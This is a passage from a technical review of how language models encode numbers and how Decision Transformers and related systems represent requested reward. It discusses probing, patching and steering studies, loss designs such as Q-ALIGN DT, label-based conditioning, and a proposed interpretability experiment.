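| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% |

Llama 2 and Mistral answered no better than chance (50%), even though a probe could decode the right answer from their activations.

The comparison favours the probes, though, because they learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the models were given one worked example. When the models trained on the same 8,000 pairs, their average rose from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' 96%. Some of the failure also had little to do with numbers. Llama 2 always chose the position that held the right answer in the worked example, and it switched positions when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers.

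Before fine-tuning, the models had information about which number was larger but didn't use it to answer this prompt. Fine-tuning may have connected that information to the output, or it may have built a new route from the digits to the answer. The accuracy figures are consistent with both. The researchers also added the probe's error to the training loss, which raised the average by another 3.2 points, but that changes how the network learns. They never altered the probed direction while a model was answering, and they acknowledge that their probes show only that the information is represented, not that the model uses it.

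The probe's near-perfect $R^2$ also depended on training on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation. A probe trained only on decimals reached an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. If these activations encode size on a single scale shared by both notations, those two probes mostly failed to recover it.

### Linear or logarithmic

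Researchers have disagreed about how language models space numbers as well as how they use them. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode numbers linearly, but *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) found logarithmic spacing, in which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200.

The scale on which a model stores target rewards would affect steering. If the scale were logarithmic, the point halfway between 10 and 90 would represent 30 instead of 50, and a shift that changed a target of 50 to 70 would change 100 to 140.

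AlQuabeh and colleagues took numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, found the average position of each group along one direction, and measured the factor by which the gap between successive groups grows. The factor is 10 if the numbers are evenly spaced along that direction and 1 if they are logarithmically spaced. They chose the direction in two ways, using principal component analysis to find the one with the most variation and partial least squares to find the one most related to the number.

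| Model | Factor, direction of most variation | Factor, direction most related to the number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Mistral's spacing of numbers looks logarithmic by one method and, within a large margin of error, linear by the other. The Llama 3.1 figure of 1.14 means little, since the numbers were barely in order along that direction. A regression trained to predict raw numbers will favour a direction that spaces them evenly, if the activations contain one. When numbers lie along a curve through thousands of dimensions, they can be evenly spaced along one direction and crowded along another. Neither measurement identifies the direction that later layers use.

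*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tries to resolve the dispute with tools from psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical quantities. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can only just tell 10 from 12 can only just tell 100 from about 120. A logarithmic scale has this property if the noise is the same everywhere along it.

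The study recorded activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, for durations from a second to a year, and for lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. It then measured the distance between every pair of activations within each set. Across 16 layers each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of model, layer and type of quantity. For numbers in the best Llama layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83–88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14–32% for even spacing. A curve with gentler compression than a logarithm fitted Llama's durations better in 9 of the 16 layers, and the study notes that its correlations can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves of similar shape.

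The paper explains the dispute by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. The base-10 logarithm rises by 0.041 from 100 to 110 and by 0.038 from 110 to 120, so a linear probe does well there. The curve is obvious over the whole range, where the logarithm rises by 1.04 from 1 to 11 but by only 0.004 from 991 to 1,001.

That account is sound, but it makes the two sides seem further apart than they were. Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted logarithms, so "linear" in their work means that a weighted sum of activations gives the logarithm. We would expect this result if AlQuabeh and colleagues are right.

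### Orderly distances and chance-level answers

The Weber's law study tested whether the models could use this geometry by asking them which of two expressions was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". On numbers, Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. On durations they scored 47.9% and 47.1%, and on distances 49.7% and 50.0%. Both models were therefore near chance on durations and distances, even though their activations placed these quantities in good logarithmic order.

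The study treats this as its most informative result. However, the questions mixed units (for example, whether a year is longer than 200 days), so a model could fail because it converted the units incorrectly, not because it couldn't compare durations. Activations for the same duration in two different units were less alike than those for two different durations in the same unit. The study's registered plan called for repeating the test with a single unit in that case, but the repeat was never run.

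The form of the question may also have lowered accuracy. When Mistral was asked to compare plain digits, such as 47 and 83, it scored exactly 50% because it favoured one answer position. But in the causal part of the study, both models compared digits with at least 97.6% accuracy.

Other models can compare quantities across units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm is larger than 1.2 m. The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close.

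The errors near the boundary show that the models relied more on two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, than on the true lengths. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, these cues explained 76% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer, while the true lengths on a common scale explained about 4%.

Sasaki and colleagues then swapped parts of the model's activations between questions. Swapping the parts they had fitted to the common scale changed the answers as predicted more often than chance, so the model represents the converted lengths to some extent. Swapping the parts fitted to the separate differences in number and unit worked better at every layer they report, so the model relied mostly on these cruder differences.

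### A causal test and its perfect probe

The Weber's law study also pushed the activations along the direction of a probe fitted to the logarithm of a number, during 200 comparison questions, and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. The table compares that shift with the average shift from pushing along ten random directions.

| Model and layer | Effect relative to random directions |
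|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest logarithmic order) | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest logarithmic order) | 2.29 times |

In Llama, the push worked where the order was weaker but had almost no effect where the order was clearest. The study's main figures of 4.1 and 1.2 come only from this model, and the contrast in Mistral is slight. The effects were also small, with the push at Llama's layer 5 moving the probability by 2.8 percentage points.

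The probe behind these pushes fitted its data perfectly at every layer, but this fit is uninformative. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, so the probe has 4,096 weights and an offset to match just 26 numbers. Barring coincidences among the activations, it could match any 26 labels, including random ones. The perfect solutions form a 4,071-dimensional family, and pushes along different members could have different effects. The study found that the main direction of variation among the 26 averages followed the logarithm, with a correlation above 0.80. This confirms the order, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction is the one the model uses.

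Researchers guard against such fits by training the same probe on random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this control, and the birth-year regressions passed it. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds that even a high score doesn't show that training produced the representation. This certainly applies to a linear reward embedding, so a researcher probing a Decision Transformer should run the same probe on an untrained copy. Overfitting is easier to avoid than it was with 26 numbers, because the model accepts any return, so the researcher can test thousands of them and hold out whole stretches of the range.

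### What a failed push can mean

The model may still use the ordered representation, because the push at Llama's layer 23 may have failed only because it had the wrong shape. The study acknowledges that late layers may read the number nonlinearly, or from several directions at once. Other work supports this explanation: in the ages and weekdays experiments, steering along a curve worked where steering in a straight line went wrong, and Sasaki and colleagues got different results depending on which quantities they fitted.

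In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the method could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B's activations, but the directions it found had little effect on the model's predictions. The model might not use the category, or it might use it in a form those directions don't capture.

The reply can be used to explain away any failure. Patching the whole activation is a better test, because it makes no assumption about shape. Zhu and colleagues found with probes that a number's value remained readable at every later token. Yet when they patched Mistral 7B's activations at tokens that weren't part of a number, the sum it produced hardly changed. A wrong assumption about shape can't explain that result, because each replacement was a real activation. The number tokens may still have held the information the model needed, so the readable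 copies elsewhere could be redundant.

The same experiment suggests another reason the push failed. Replacing activations at the number tokens changed the sum greatly before layer 14 but very little after layer 20, when the last token of the prompt mattered most. If Llama moves numbers between tokens in a similar way, a push at the number's own token in layer 23 would come too late, whatever its shape. The Weber's law study cites Zhu and colleagues for the finding that late layers retain numbers without using them, but Zhu and colleagues were writing about token positions.

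For a reward input, the natural places to intervene are therefore the return token in early layers and the state token in later ones. If replacing the whole vector at both tokens in every step of the window did not change the action, the model probably did not use the target.

### A signal for expected success

The work closest to reward in language models concerns a different kind of reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for the value of a partly written answer, which they define as

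$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r \mid s_t\,\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and $r$ is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if not. The value is the model's chance of success if it continues in its own way.

Xu and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to predict this value, then removed the inputs it weighted least. The probe did about as well with 1% of the residual stream's coordinates as with all of them. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons, by analogy with cells in the brain.

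Before the model began its answer, the probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong only 67% of the time, on average over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking by question length alone was correct 62% of the time, so some of the probe's signal may be a rough estimate of difficulty. At the end of the answer, the probe's ranking accuracy was mostly above 80%.

The coordinates were fairly stable. Three different sets of questions yielded coordinates that overlapped far more than chance, and a probe trained on competition mathematics also worked on school problems. A base model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning shared about 44% of their top 1% of coordinates, compared with 1% expected by chance.

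To see whether the model needs these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy on competition mathematics, average of four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Top 1% by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

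In the layer used for this comparison, accuracy fell by 16 to 40 points on three reasoning benchmarks but changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising by 3.6 points on one and falling by 3.0 on the other.

The model therefore depends on some information in these coordinates, but that information may not be the value. A coordinate can carry several kinds of information, and setting it to zero removes all of them. Solutions to mathematics problems are also much longer than factual answers, so small errors have more chances to ruin them. If zeroing the coordinates added a 1-in-700 risk of a ruinous error at each token, it would halve the success rate on a 500-token solution but lower it by less than 1% on a five-token answer. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and note that they may have selected coordinates with unusually large activations or ones that would change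 with another sample of answers. A sharper test would raise or lower the estimated value without removing other information, and check whether the model became more or less likely to revise its work.

### Expected reward and commanded reward

Even a proven value signal would differ from a conditioning signal, because value is the reward a model is expected to obtain and a conditioning signal is the reward someone has requested. A probe for reward in a Decision Transformer could detect the expected reward, and researchers could mistake that for evidence about how the model encodes the requested reward.

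The two are easy to confuse because they agree whenever the model does as it is told. If a model with 50 points left to collect reliably collects 50, then 50 is both its instruction and its prospects. They separate only when something goes wrong:

| Case | Return-to-go | Reward to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows its target | 50 | About 50 |
| The target exceeds what any play can earn | 150 | At most 90 |
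| Bad luck leaves only 10 points within reach | 40 | At most 10 |
| The model ignores its target and plays its best | 50 | 90 |

Recorded games make the confusion worse because the return can be inferred from the position and past moves. A probe trained on such games could predict the return even if no information from the return token had reached the state token. To rule this out, a researcher would hold the game fixed, change the return, and test the probe on cases like the last three in the table.

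Passing a causal test doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *How's it going*, a summary of research at New York University, describes language models trained in a maze of emoji, some of which brought reward and others punishment. The researchers extracted directions for rewarded and punished moves. The resulting axis also tracked whether the models answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, and pushing activations along it changed the models' expressed confidence, backtracking and refusals. Pushing activations along the axis also worked on models that had never been trained in the maze.

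The axis can be read and it changes behaviour, tests that many probed quantities fail. But the researchers interpret it as a measure of how well things are going for the model's goals, and no one had given the models a numerical target. The author told a reader that it was still unknown whether the axis followed the total reward of a whole run. In a Decision Transformer, pushing along a direction for commanded reward should make the model play for a higher score from the same position, while pushing along one for expected reward might only make it act as if it were already winning.

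## Whether training data and objective decide the outcome

A Decision Transformer receives the target return through a linear embedding that preserves the order of the values, yet some trained models barely respond to it. With good data, a graded input may be enough to produce a graded response. Alternatively, the training objective may have to require a graded response explicitly, which the ordinary imitation loss does not.

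If a model learns a graded response to reward only when training requires it, changing the loss should turn a flat response into a graded one, even with the same embedding. Yang and Zhang tried this with Q-ALIGN DT. Their evidence is direct because their models take a real reward input, but it covers only behaviour.

### A loss that penalises the wrong order

Existing models barely responded to the target return on HalfCheetah. With targets spaced evenly from 0 to 100, a model that scored 50 every time would have a root-mean-square error of $100/\sqrt{12}$, or 28.9. On data from a moderately good agent, the standard Decision Transformer's error was 29.2, and three other models had errors between 28.1 and 28.9. Only RADT, which feeds the return into the network through a separate path, did noticeably better, at 25.2.

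Q-ALIGN DT adds a second network, called a Q-function or critic, which estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes a particular action in situation $s$. Yang and Zhang require that this estimate never fall as the target $R$ rises:

$$\frac{\partial\, Q(s, \pi(s, R))}{\partial R} \ge 0$$

where $\pi(s,R)$ is the action the model chooses. They don't compute this derivative. Instead, they run the model twice on each stretch of recorded play, once with the recorded returns and once with a random amount $\delta$ added to all of them. If the critic's estimate moves in the opposite direction from $\delta$, the model pays a penalty of

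$$\left|\,Q(s, \pi(s, R+\delta)) - Q(s, \pi(s, R))\,\right|$$

and otherwise it pays nothing. Training minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of this penalty.

For example, suppose the recorded return is 50 and the model's action at that target has an estimated value of 48. The script raises the target by 20 to 70, where the model's action has an estimated value of 45. The value fell by 3 when the target rose, so the penalty is 3. Training treats the 48 as fixed and adjusts the model to increase the estimated value of its action at 70. If that value had been 52, the penalty would have been zero, even though the value would have risen by only 4.

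Yang and Zhang also tried rewarding the model for widening the gap when the order was already right. The score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on one Hopper dataset and from 95.1 to 14.3 on one Walker dataset. They suggest that this version pushes actions into regions where the critic is unreliable.

The random shifts have a standard deviation of 10,000 or 15,000 points for the three standard robots, while Hopper's returns span only about 3,250 points. About three quarters of the comparisons for Hopper therefore involve a shift larger than that whole range, and few comparisons test the order of close targets such as 50 and 55. The method also relies on the continuous input, because a table of learned vectors would have no trained entries for such extreme returns.

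### Results on the robot benchmarks

Over nine robot datasets, Q-ALIGN DT's average tracking error was 9.0, less than half that of the standard model or RADT. RADT still tracked better on two of the three Hopper datasets. When the target was the best possible performance, Q-ALIGN DT scored a total of 856.9 over the nine datasets, compared with 685.4 for the standard model.

The three HalfCheetah datasets help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. If a model followed its target perfectly up to its best score $m$ and then stayed there, its error would be $\sqrt{(100-m)^3/300}$. The last column gives this error for Q-ALIGN DT's best scores of 57.1, 65.3 and 98.8.

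| HalfCheetah data | Standard model | Q-ALIGN DT | Perfect tracking up to Q-ALIGN DT's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 30.9 | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| Medium | 29.2 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Medium and expert | 19.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Most of Q-ALIGN DT's remaining error on HalfCheetah therefore seems to come from targets it can't reach. The new loss produces a graded response to targets below the highest one the model can reach, and that limit depends heavily on how good the recorded runs were.

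Yang and Zhang also changed the architecture, adding a small convolution that mixes information from neighbouring tokens. The convolution alone reduced the standard model's average error from 21.4 to 19.3, and the new loss alone reduced it to 12.8. This is the best available evidence on whether embedding or training determines how faithfully the model responds to the return, because the new loss made the response much more faithful without changing how the return enters the model.

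Besides requiring order, the new loss uses a critic that supplies information about which actions are better. But a critic alone doesn't produce tracking. Two earlier methods, QT and QCS, use a critic to push the model towards high-value actions regardless of the target, and their average errors were 34.2 and 32.8, both higher than the standard model's.

A model can sometimes learn a graded response even when training doesn't explicitly require one. The original Decision Transformer matched its target returns in some tasks with the ordinary loss. Imitation can be enough when the return helps to predict the recorded action.

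### Order is a weak demand

A perfectly flat response never violates the constraint, because the estimated value doesn't fall as the target rises. In practice, training probably drives the model away from flatness. A nearly flat network will fluctuate a little, and every correction either raises the value of the action for a higher target or lowers the value of the action for a lower one.

A response that rises in steps also satisfies the constraint, and one experiment by Yang and Zhang produced something close to it. In their full method, the critic keeps learning alongside the model, using the actions the model would choose if every return were raised by a fixed amount. When they froze the critic before training the model, but kept the same embedding, data and penalty for the wrong order, the average error rose from 9.1 to 23.1. The robots responded to the target only above a threshold.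 At low targets, they collapsed within the first few steps and scored almost nothing.

This works only if the critic is reasonably good. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual returns was 0.94 on one Hopper dataset, but only 0.36 and 0.26 in two mazes where reward is rare.

Yang and Zhang support the method with a theorem about how many policies a model could learn. It builds on an earlier result that bounds how far the expected return falls short of the target. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the bound is

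$$\text{target} - \text{expected return} \;\le\; H^2\left(\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $N$ is the amount of data and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. Suppose there are four possible actions and three targets. A model can assign actions to targets in $4^3 = 64$ ways in each situation, but in only 20 of them does the value never fall as the target rises. Fewer candidate policies give a smaller bound.

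The improvement is modest because the bound depends on the fourth root of a logarithm. Going from 64 to 20 lowers the bound by about 8%, far less than the drop in error that Yang and Zhang measured. The theorem also assumes finitely many situations and actions, while these robots have continuous ones. Its strongest version removes the number of actions from the bound by assuming that this number grows no faster than the number of targets. The underlying result requires a nearly deterministic environment and data that cover the requested return.

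More importantly for steerability, the bound limits only how far a model falls short of the target. It allows overshooting, which is the main problem at low targets in HalfCheetah. It also allows a flat response, since 4 of the 20 ordered assignments use the same action for every target.

### From requested reward to requested speed

A harder test used HalfCheetah-vel, a related task that rewards the robot for matching a set speed between 0 and 3. Yang and Zhang took models trained on ordinary HalfCheetah data and controlled their speed only through the target return. They tried 40 returns to find good settings for the slowest and fastest speeds. They then set the return for every speed in between by linear interpolation, which would fail if speed stayed flat or changed very unevenly as the return moved between those two settings.

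| Model | Return over 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Q-ALIGN DT | −142.3 |
| RADT | −754.7 |
| Standard Decision Transformer | −764.6 |
| QT | −824.6 |
| QCS | −1,298.7 |

The return is minus the total deviation from the requested speed, minus a penalty for effort. Q-ALIGN DT was therefore off by at most about 0.7 per step on average. The standard model lost about 3.8 per step, more than the whole range of requested speeds, probably because it kept running at roughly the speeds in its training data. Methods trained on the speed task itself scored between −273.6 and −38.6.

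The search for the two end settings used trials in the new task, although Yang and Zhang call this zero-shot transfer. With 5 candidate returns instead of 40, the score fell only to −158.5. The advantage was smaller at speeds from 4 to 10, and RADT came closer to the requested speed at 6, 7 and 8.

The robot's speed at each moment also varied with the target, which makes it less likely that the model only switches between full speed and stopping. However, the published curves average 30 runs, so they could hide switches that happen at different times in different runs. Yang and Zhang did not examine the model's activations. The network could encode the target as a line, a curve or a series of ordered steps and still satisfy their constraint.

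### Robots that receive one of two labels

Some recent large systems avoid a continuous reward input. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence describe a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In their training method, RECAP, the only rating the model receives for each recorded movement is the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

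The advantage is a continuous quantity. A separate network estimates from the images how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Suppose the estimate is 300 steps at one moment and, 50 steps later, 230. The robot used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer, so its movements have an advantage of 20. RECAP then compares the advantage with a threshold for that task. If the threshold is 15, movements with advantages of 20 and 200 both get the positive label.

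During fine-tuning, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts counted as positive for most tasks. They lowered this share to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot did reliably but slowly. Making the label stricter or looser means changing the threshold, relabelling the data and training again. They also labelled every human correction as positive, whatever its estimated advantage.

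When folding varied laundry and making espresso, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, with roughly half as many failures. It also folded T-shirts and shorts much faster than models trained on the same data with two other reinforcement-learning methods. These results show that the whole method works, but not that two labels are better than a number, because Amin and colleagues did not test a continuous advantage. In the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) list the threshold among several practical choices that may not be optimal.

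Using two labels instead of a continuous value has practical benefits. A language-based model can take them as text, without a new input layer. Errors in the estimated advantage change the label only near the threshold. The "positive" label appeared many times in training, while a target return of 150 may lie far outside the training data. Users also rarely need intermediate levels of performance, since someone who asks a robot for espresso usually wants it made as well as the robot can.

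### A continuous dial from two labels

RECAP leaves out the label in 30% of training examples, so the same network can act with or without it. This makes it possible to use guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the effect of a label. Amin and colleagues take its use for improving policies from earlier work by Frans and colleagues. The guided policy chooses action $a$ in situation $o$ with a probability proportional to

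$$\pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a strength that the user can set to any value. Suppose a robot chooses the better of two grips 60% of the time without a label and 80% of the time with the positive label.

| Strength $\beta$ | Chance of the better grip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 97% |

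The chance of the better grip rises smoothly with $\beta$ because each extra unit multiplies the odds by 8/3. The network gives one answer with the label and one without, and a formula outside the network uses $\beta$ to combine them, so the network itself never receives $\beta$. A model with two completely separate internal states could therefore respond smoothly to $\beta$, so a smooth response is no evidence of a graded encoding.

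The robot's movements are continuous, so the system builds each one by refining random noise in small steps. At every step it takes the unlabelled refinement and adds $\beta$ times the difference between the labelled and unlabelled ones. This resembles steering with a difference of activations, except that the addition happens at the network's output.

Guidance controls how strongly the robot favors good movements, but it doesn't let a user request a particular amount of reward. Amin and colleagues normally use a guidance strength, $\beta$, of 1, which is the same as supplying the positive label, and sometimes use values between 1.5 and 2.5. They warn that high values push movements to the edge of what the model has learned and can make them too aggressive. They don't report how performance changes with $\beta$, so it is unclear how well adjusting it works on these robots.

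### Quality labels for language models

Language-model developers had already tried several ways to supply a reward without a linear layer. Quark (2022) sorted a model's outputs into bins by reward and gave each bin its own learned token. SteerLM (2023) and Hu and colleagues (2023) wrote scores into the prompt as text.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to every stage of training. A language model gave each document an overall rating from 1 to 5 and wrote a short critique. The researchers put either the critique or one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of the document and trained on the result. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with the labels averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training. In some experiments, labelled training needed up to 2.8 times less computation to reach the same performance.

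Labels also let a model learn from weaker documents without imitating them when a user asks for something better. With enough compute, training only on top-rated mathematics documents made performance worse, while adding lower-rated documents with their labels kept performance improving.

The researchers also tried every label on the same trained model, which gives a rough response curve. These scores come from a model that continued training on a broad mixture of text, with labels on its mathematics and code documents:

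| Label in the prompt | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Coding (HumanEval) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 51.7 |

The average rises until "medium-high" and then falls. In a model trained further on code alone, "medium-low" gave the best HumanEval score, 44.8, while "high" gave 36.0, about the same as ordinary training.

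The headline gains for specialised models depend on using the best label for each test. With those labels, the models gain 8.2 and 10.1 points on two mathematics tests and 9.2 and 11.0 on two coding tests. Always asking for "high" would reduce the gains to 5.5 and 9.6 points in mathematics and 0.4 and 0.7 in coding.

The model may well have learned the order of the labels even though the curve rises and then falls, because the labels measure how good a document looks to a general-purpose judge, not whether a program passes a test. Only about 3.5% of the code documents had the top rating, and Cui and colleagues describe many of them as formulaic. On the second coding test, the average length of the model's programs rose with every label, from 898 characters at "low" to 1,474 at "high". Each figure comes from the stage of training that suited that label best, so training time may explain part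 of the trend. Programs written under "high" also failed more often because they tried to load software that the test environment lacked.

### What each format can teach a network

These formats give a network different opportunities to learn what lies between a low reward and a high one.

| Format | Training examples between the extremes | Where an order could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Number through a linear layer | Every value in the data | The embedding |
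| Two labels | None | Two points have no middle to order |
| Five labels in words | Three levels | Training, and the usual meanings of the words |
| Score written in digits | Every value in the data | Number codes the model already has |
| Written critique | Many, but not on one scale | The meaning of the text |

Subtracting the average activation for "Advantage: negative" from the average for "Advantage: positive" would give a direction whether or not the network treated advantage as a quantity, because any two different activations define a direction. Training includes no examples of what the network should do halfway between the two averages. The unlabeled examples don't show this either, because the right prediction for them is a mixture of good and bad movements rather than a movement of middling quality.

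With five labels, a researcher can test for order by checking whether the activation for "medium" lies between those of its neighbours. A positive result would be hard to attribute to reward training, though, because a language model has already learned that "medium" comes between "low" and "high". Meaningless labels would avoid this problem.

Cui and colleagues nearly compared continuous and discrete labels directly. For one set of training examples, they had a language model judge pairs and converted its choices into a continuous score for each example. They then divided the scores into the same five labels to keep the training procedure unchanged, so no model received the score itself. The new labels raised the average from 45.4 to 46.1. The closest comparison is still the caption experiments, in which a graded input controlled length far more precisely than a table of separate vectors,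 but they apply to reward only by analogy.

Writing the score in digits keeps the intermediate values, but the model then encodes the score using its existing representations of numbers, which can mix a number's size with its digits. The model might therefore represent scores of 7.9 and 8.0 less similarly than it should, and fine-tuning on scores could favour either the size code or the digit code.

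A critique can specify accuracy without specifying length, which a single score can't do, but it can't be varied along a continuous scale. Cui and colleagues tried 50 critiques for the broad mixture and kept the one that worked best. It raised the average to 55.7, from 53.1 with labels. Results improved by 18.3 points on school mathematics but fell by 5.1 on the harder problems.

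## What inspecting the reward input would reveal about steerability

Even a response curve as good as Q-ALIGN DT's doesn't show how the network encodes its target. The encoding matters when someone wants a target that was rare in training or has to repair a model that barely responds to its target. Existing methods can distinguish the four views in a single trained model.

### An experiment to separate the four views

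The experiment needs a game with returns from 0 to 1 and a Decision Transformer trained without returns between 0.4 and 0.6. The game should give all its reward at the end, like Bloom's grid worlds. If it gives rewards along the way, removing episodes with final scores in that band could still leave the withheld values in the training data. For example, an episode that ends on 0.9 and gives 0.4 halfway through has a return-to-go of 0.5 in its second half. The game should also involve little luck, and a good player should be able to finish on 0.5. A second model, trained on all the episodes, provides a comparison.

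In a first sweep, the researcher holds a recorded situation fixed, runs the model at targets of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and saves the output and every layer's activations. The saved output should be the probability of each action or the robot's exact movement, because the chosen action can flip abruptly even when the model's preference changes smoothly. If the model's window contains several return tokens, they should all shift together, as in Yang and Zhang's method. A second sweep could change only the latest return, which is the one that matters in theory, according to Wang and colleagues. If the output changed less than in the first sweep, the network would be getting part of its target from older tokens.

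The next step is to train a linear probe on each layer, using only targets outside the withheld band, and test it on targets inside the band. If the activations move along a line as the target changes, the probe should predict about 0.5 for a target of 0.5. If the network encodes targets in the band as if they were neighbouring values, the probe will predict about 0.3 or 0.7 instead. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the ordering comes from the embedding alone.

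*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) also uses probing followed by intervention, in networks that plan routes. One of its precedents is a study of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose network linearly encodes the best move several turns ahead and relies on that information in some positions.

To intervene on reward, the researcher runs the model at a target of 0.2 and replaces the activation that carries the target, trying three replacements:

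- the activation recorded at a target of 0.8, to check that this part of the network affects the action at all
- the activation recorded at 0.5
- a half-and-half mixture of the activations for 0.2 and 0.8

Comparing the recorded activation for 0.5 with the mixture of the activations for 0.2 and 0.8 tests whether the path between those two is straight. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar test, which applies to reward by analogy. Its transformers keep separate estimates of two interacting agents. Replacing an estimate with one from a different sequence changed the transformers' predictions accordingly, and partially replacing it gave intermediate predictions. The paper takes this as a sign that the transformers learned a function instead of memorising cases.

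Such mixtures are informative only in early or middle layers. A linear layer computes the action scores from the final vector, so mixing two final vectors always gives intermediate scores, even in a network with only two ways of playing.

The saved activations also show how sensitive the network is at each target. If $h(R)$ is a late-layer vector at the state token, its sensitivity is approximately

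$$S(R) = \frac{\lVert h(R+0.01) - h(R) \rVert}{0.01}$$

This is a simpler version of the weekday sensitivity maps that Gupta and colleagues made, because only one number varies here. The direction of the change is as useful as its size. If the targets from 0 to 1 lie on a line, the vector moves in the same direction at 0.2 and at 0.8, but if they cover half a circle, the two directions differ by 108 degrees.

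The last step is to play about 100 full episodes at each target. Plotting every score shows whether an average of 0.5 comes from episodes that score near 0.5 or from a mixture of good and bad ones.

| Test | One direction | Curve | Separate states | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep of the target | Output changes gradually | Output changes gradually | Output stays constant, then jumps | Output hardly changes |
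| Linear probe on the withheld band | Reads 0.5 as about 0.5 | Drifts away from the true value as the curve bends | Reads 0.5 as a value from a neighbouring range | Fails at the state token |
| Patching | The mixture acts like an intermediate target | The recorded activation for 0.5 works better than the mixture | Both give the play of an existing range | Nothing changes the action |
| Sensitivity along the sweep | Fairly even, in one direction | Fairly even, in a turning direction | Low within ranges, with spikes between them | Near zero throughout |
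| Scores over full episodes | Rise through the band | Rise through the band | Form plateaus, or mix two kinds of game | Stay flat |

The sweep and the final scores can't distinguish a line from a curve, and patching might also miss a gentle curve. On the half circle, averaging the vectors for 0.2 and 0.8 gives a vector with only 59% of the normal length, but it points exactly towards the vector for 0.5, and layer normalization could restore its length. The sensitivity test would still reveal the curve, because the direction it measures would turn as the reward changes.

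A spike in sensitivity is harder to interpret because the missing data could have caused it. If the spike lies inside the withheld band and the comparison model has no such spike, the gap in the data is the likely cause. If both models have the spike, the network sorts returns into separate states even when its training data covers every value.

### How much of this researchers have done

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have probed, patched or measured sensitivity along a reward input. Yang and Zhang measured only response curves. *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers* measures properties such as the length and orthogonality of state embeddings and transformer outputs in a related type of model, and links them to performance, but it does not study the target.

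Bloom's work from 2023 is still the closest precedent. The one-layer study, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, includes a sweep of the target and a response curve, and recommends varying the return as a way to find the parts of a network that matter. The patching experiment is in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, which measures success as the share of the difference between two runs that a patch restores:

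$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{unpatched}}{\text{donor} - \text{unpatched}}$$

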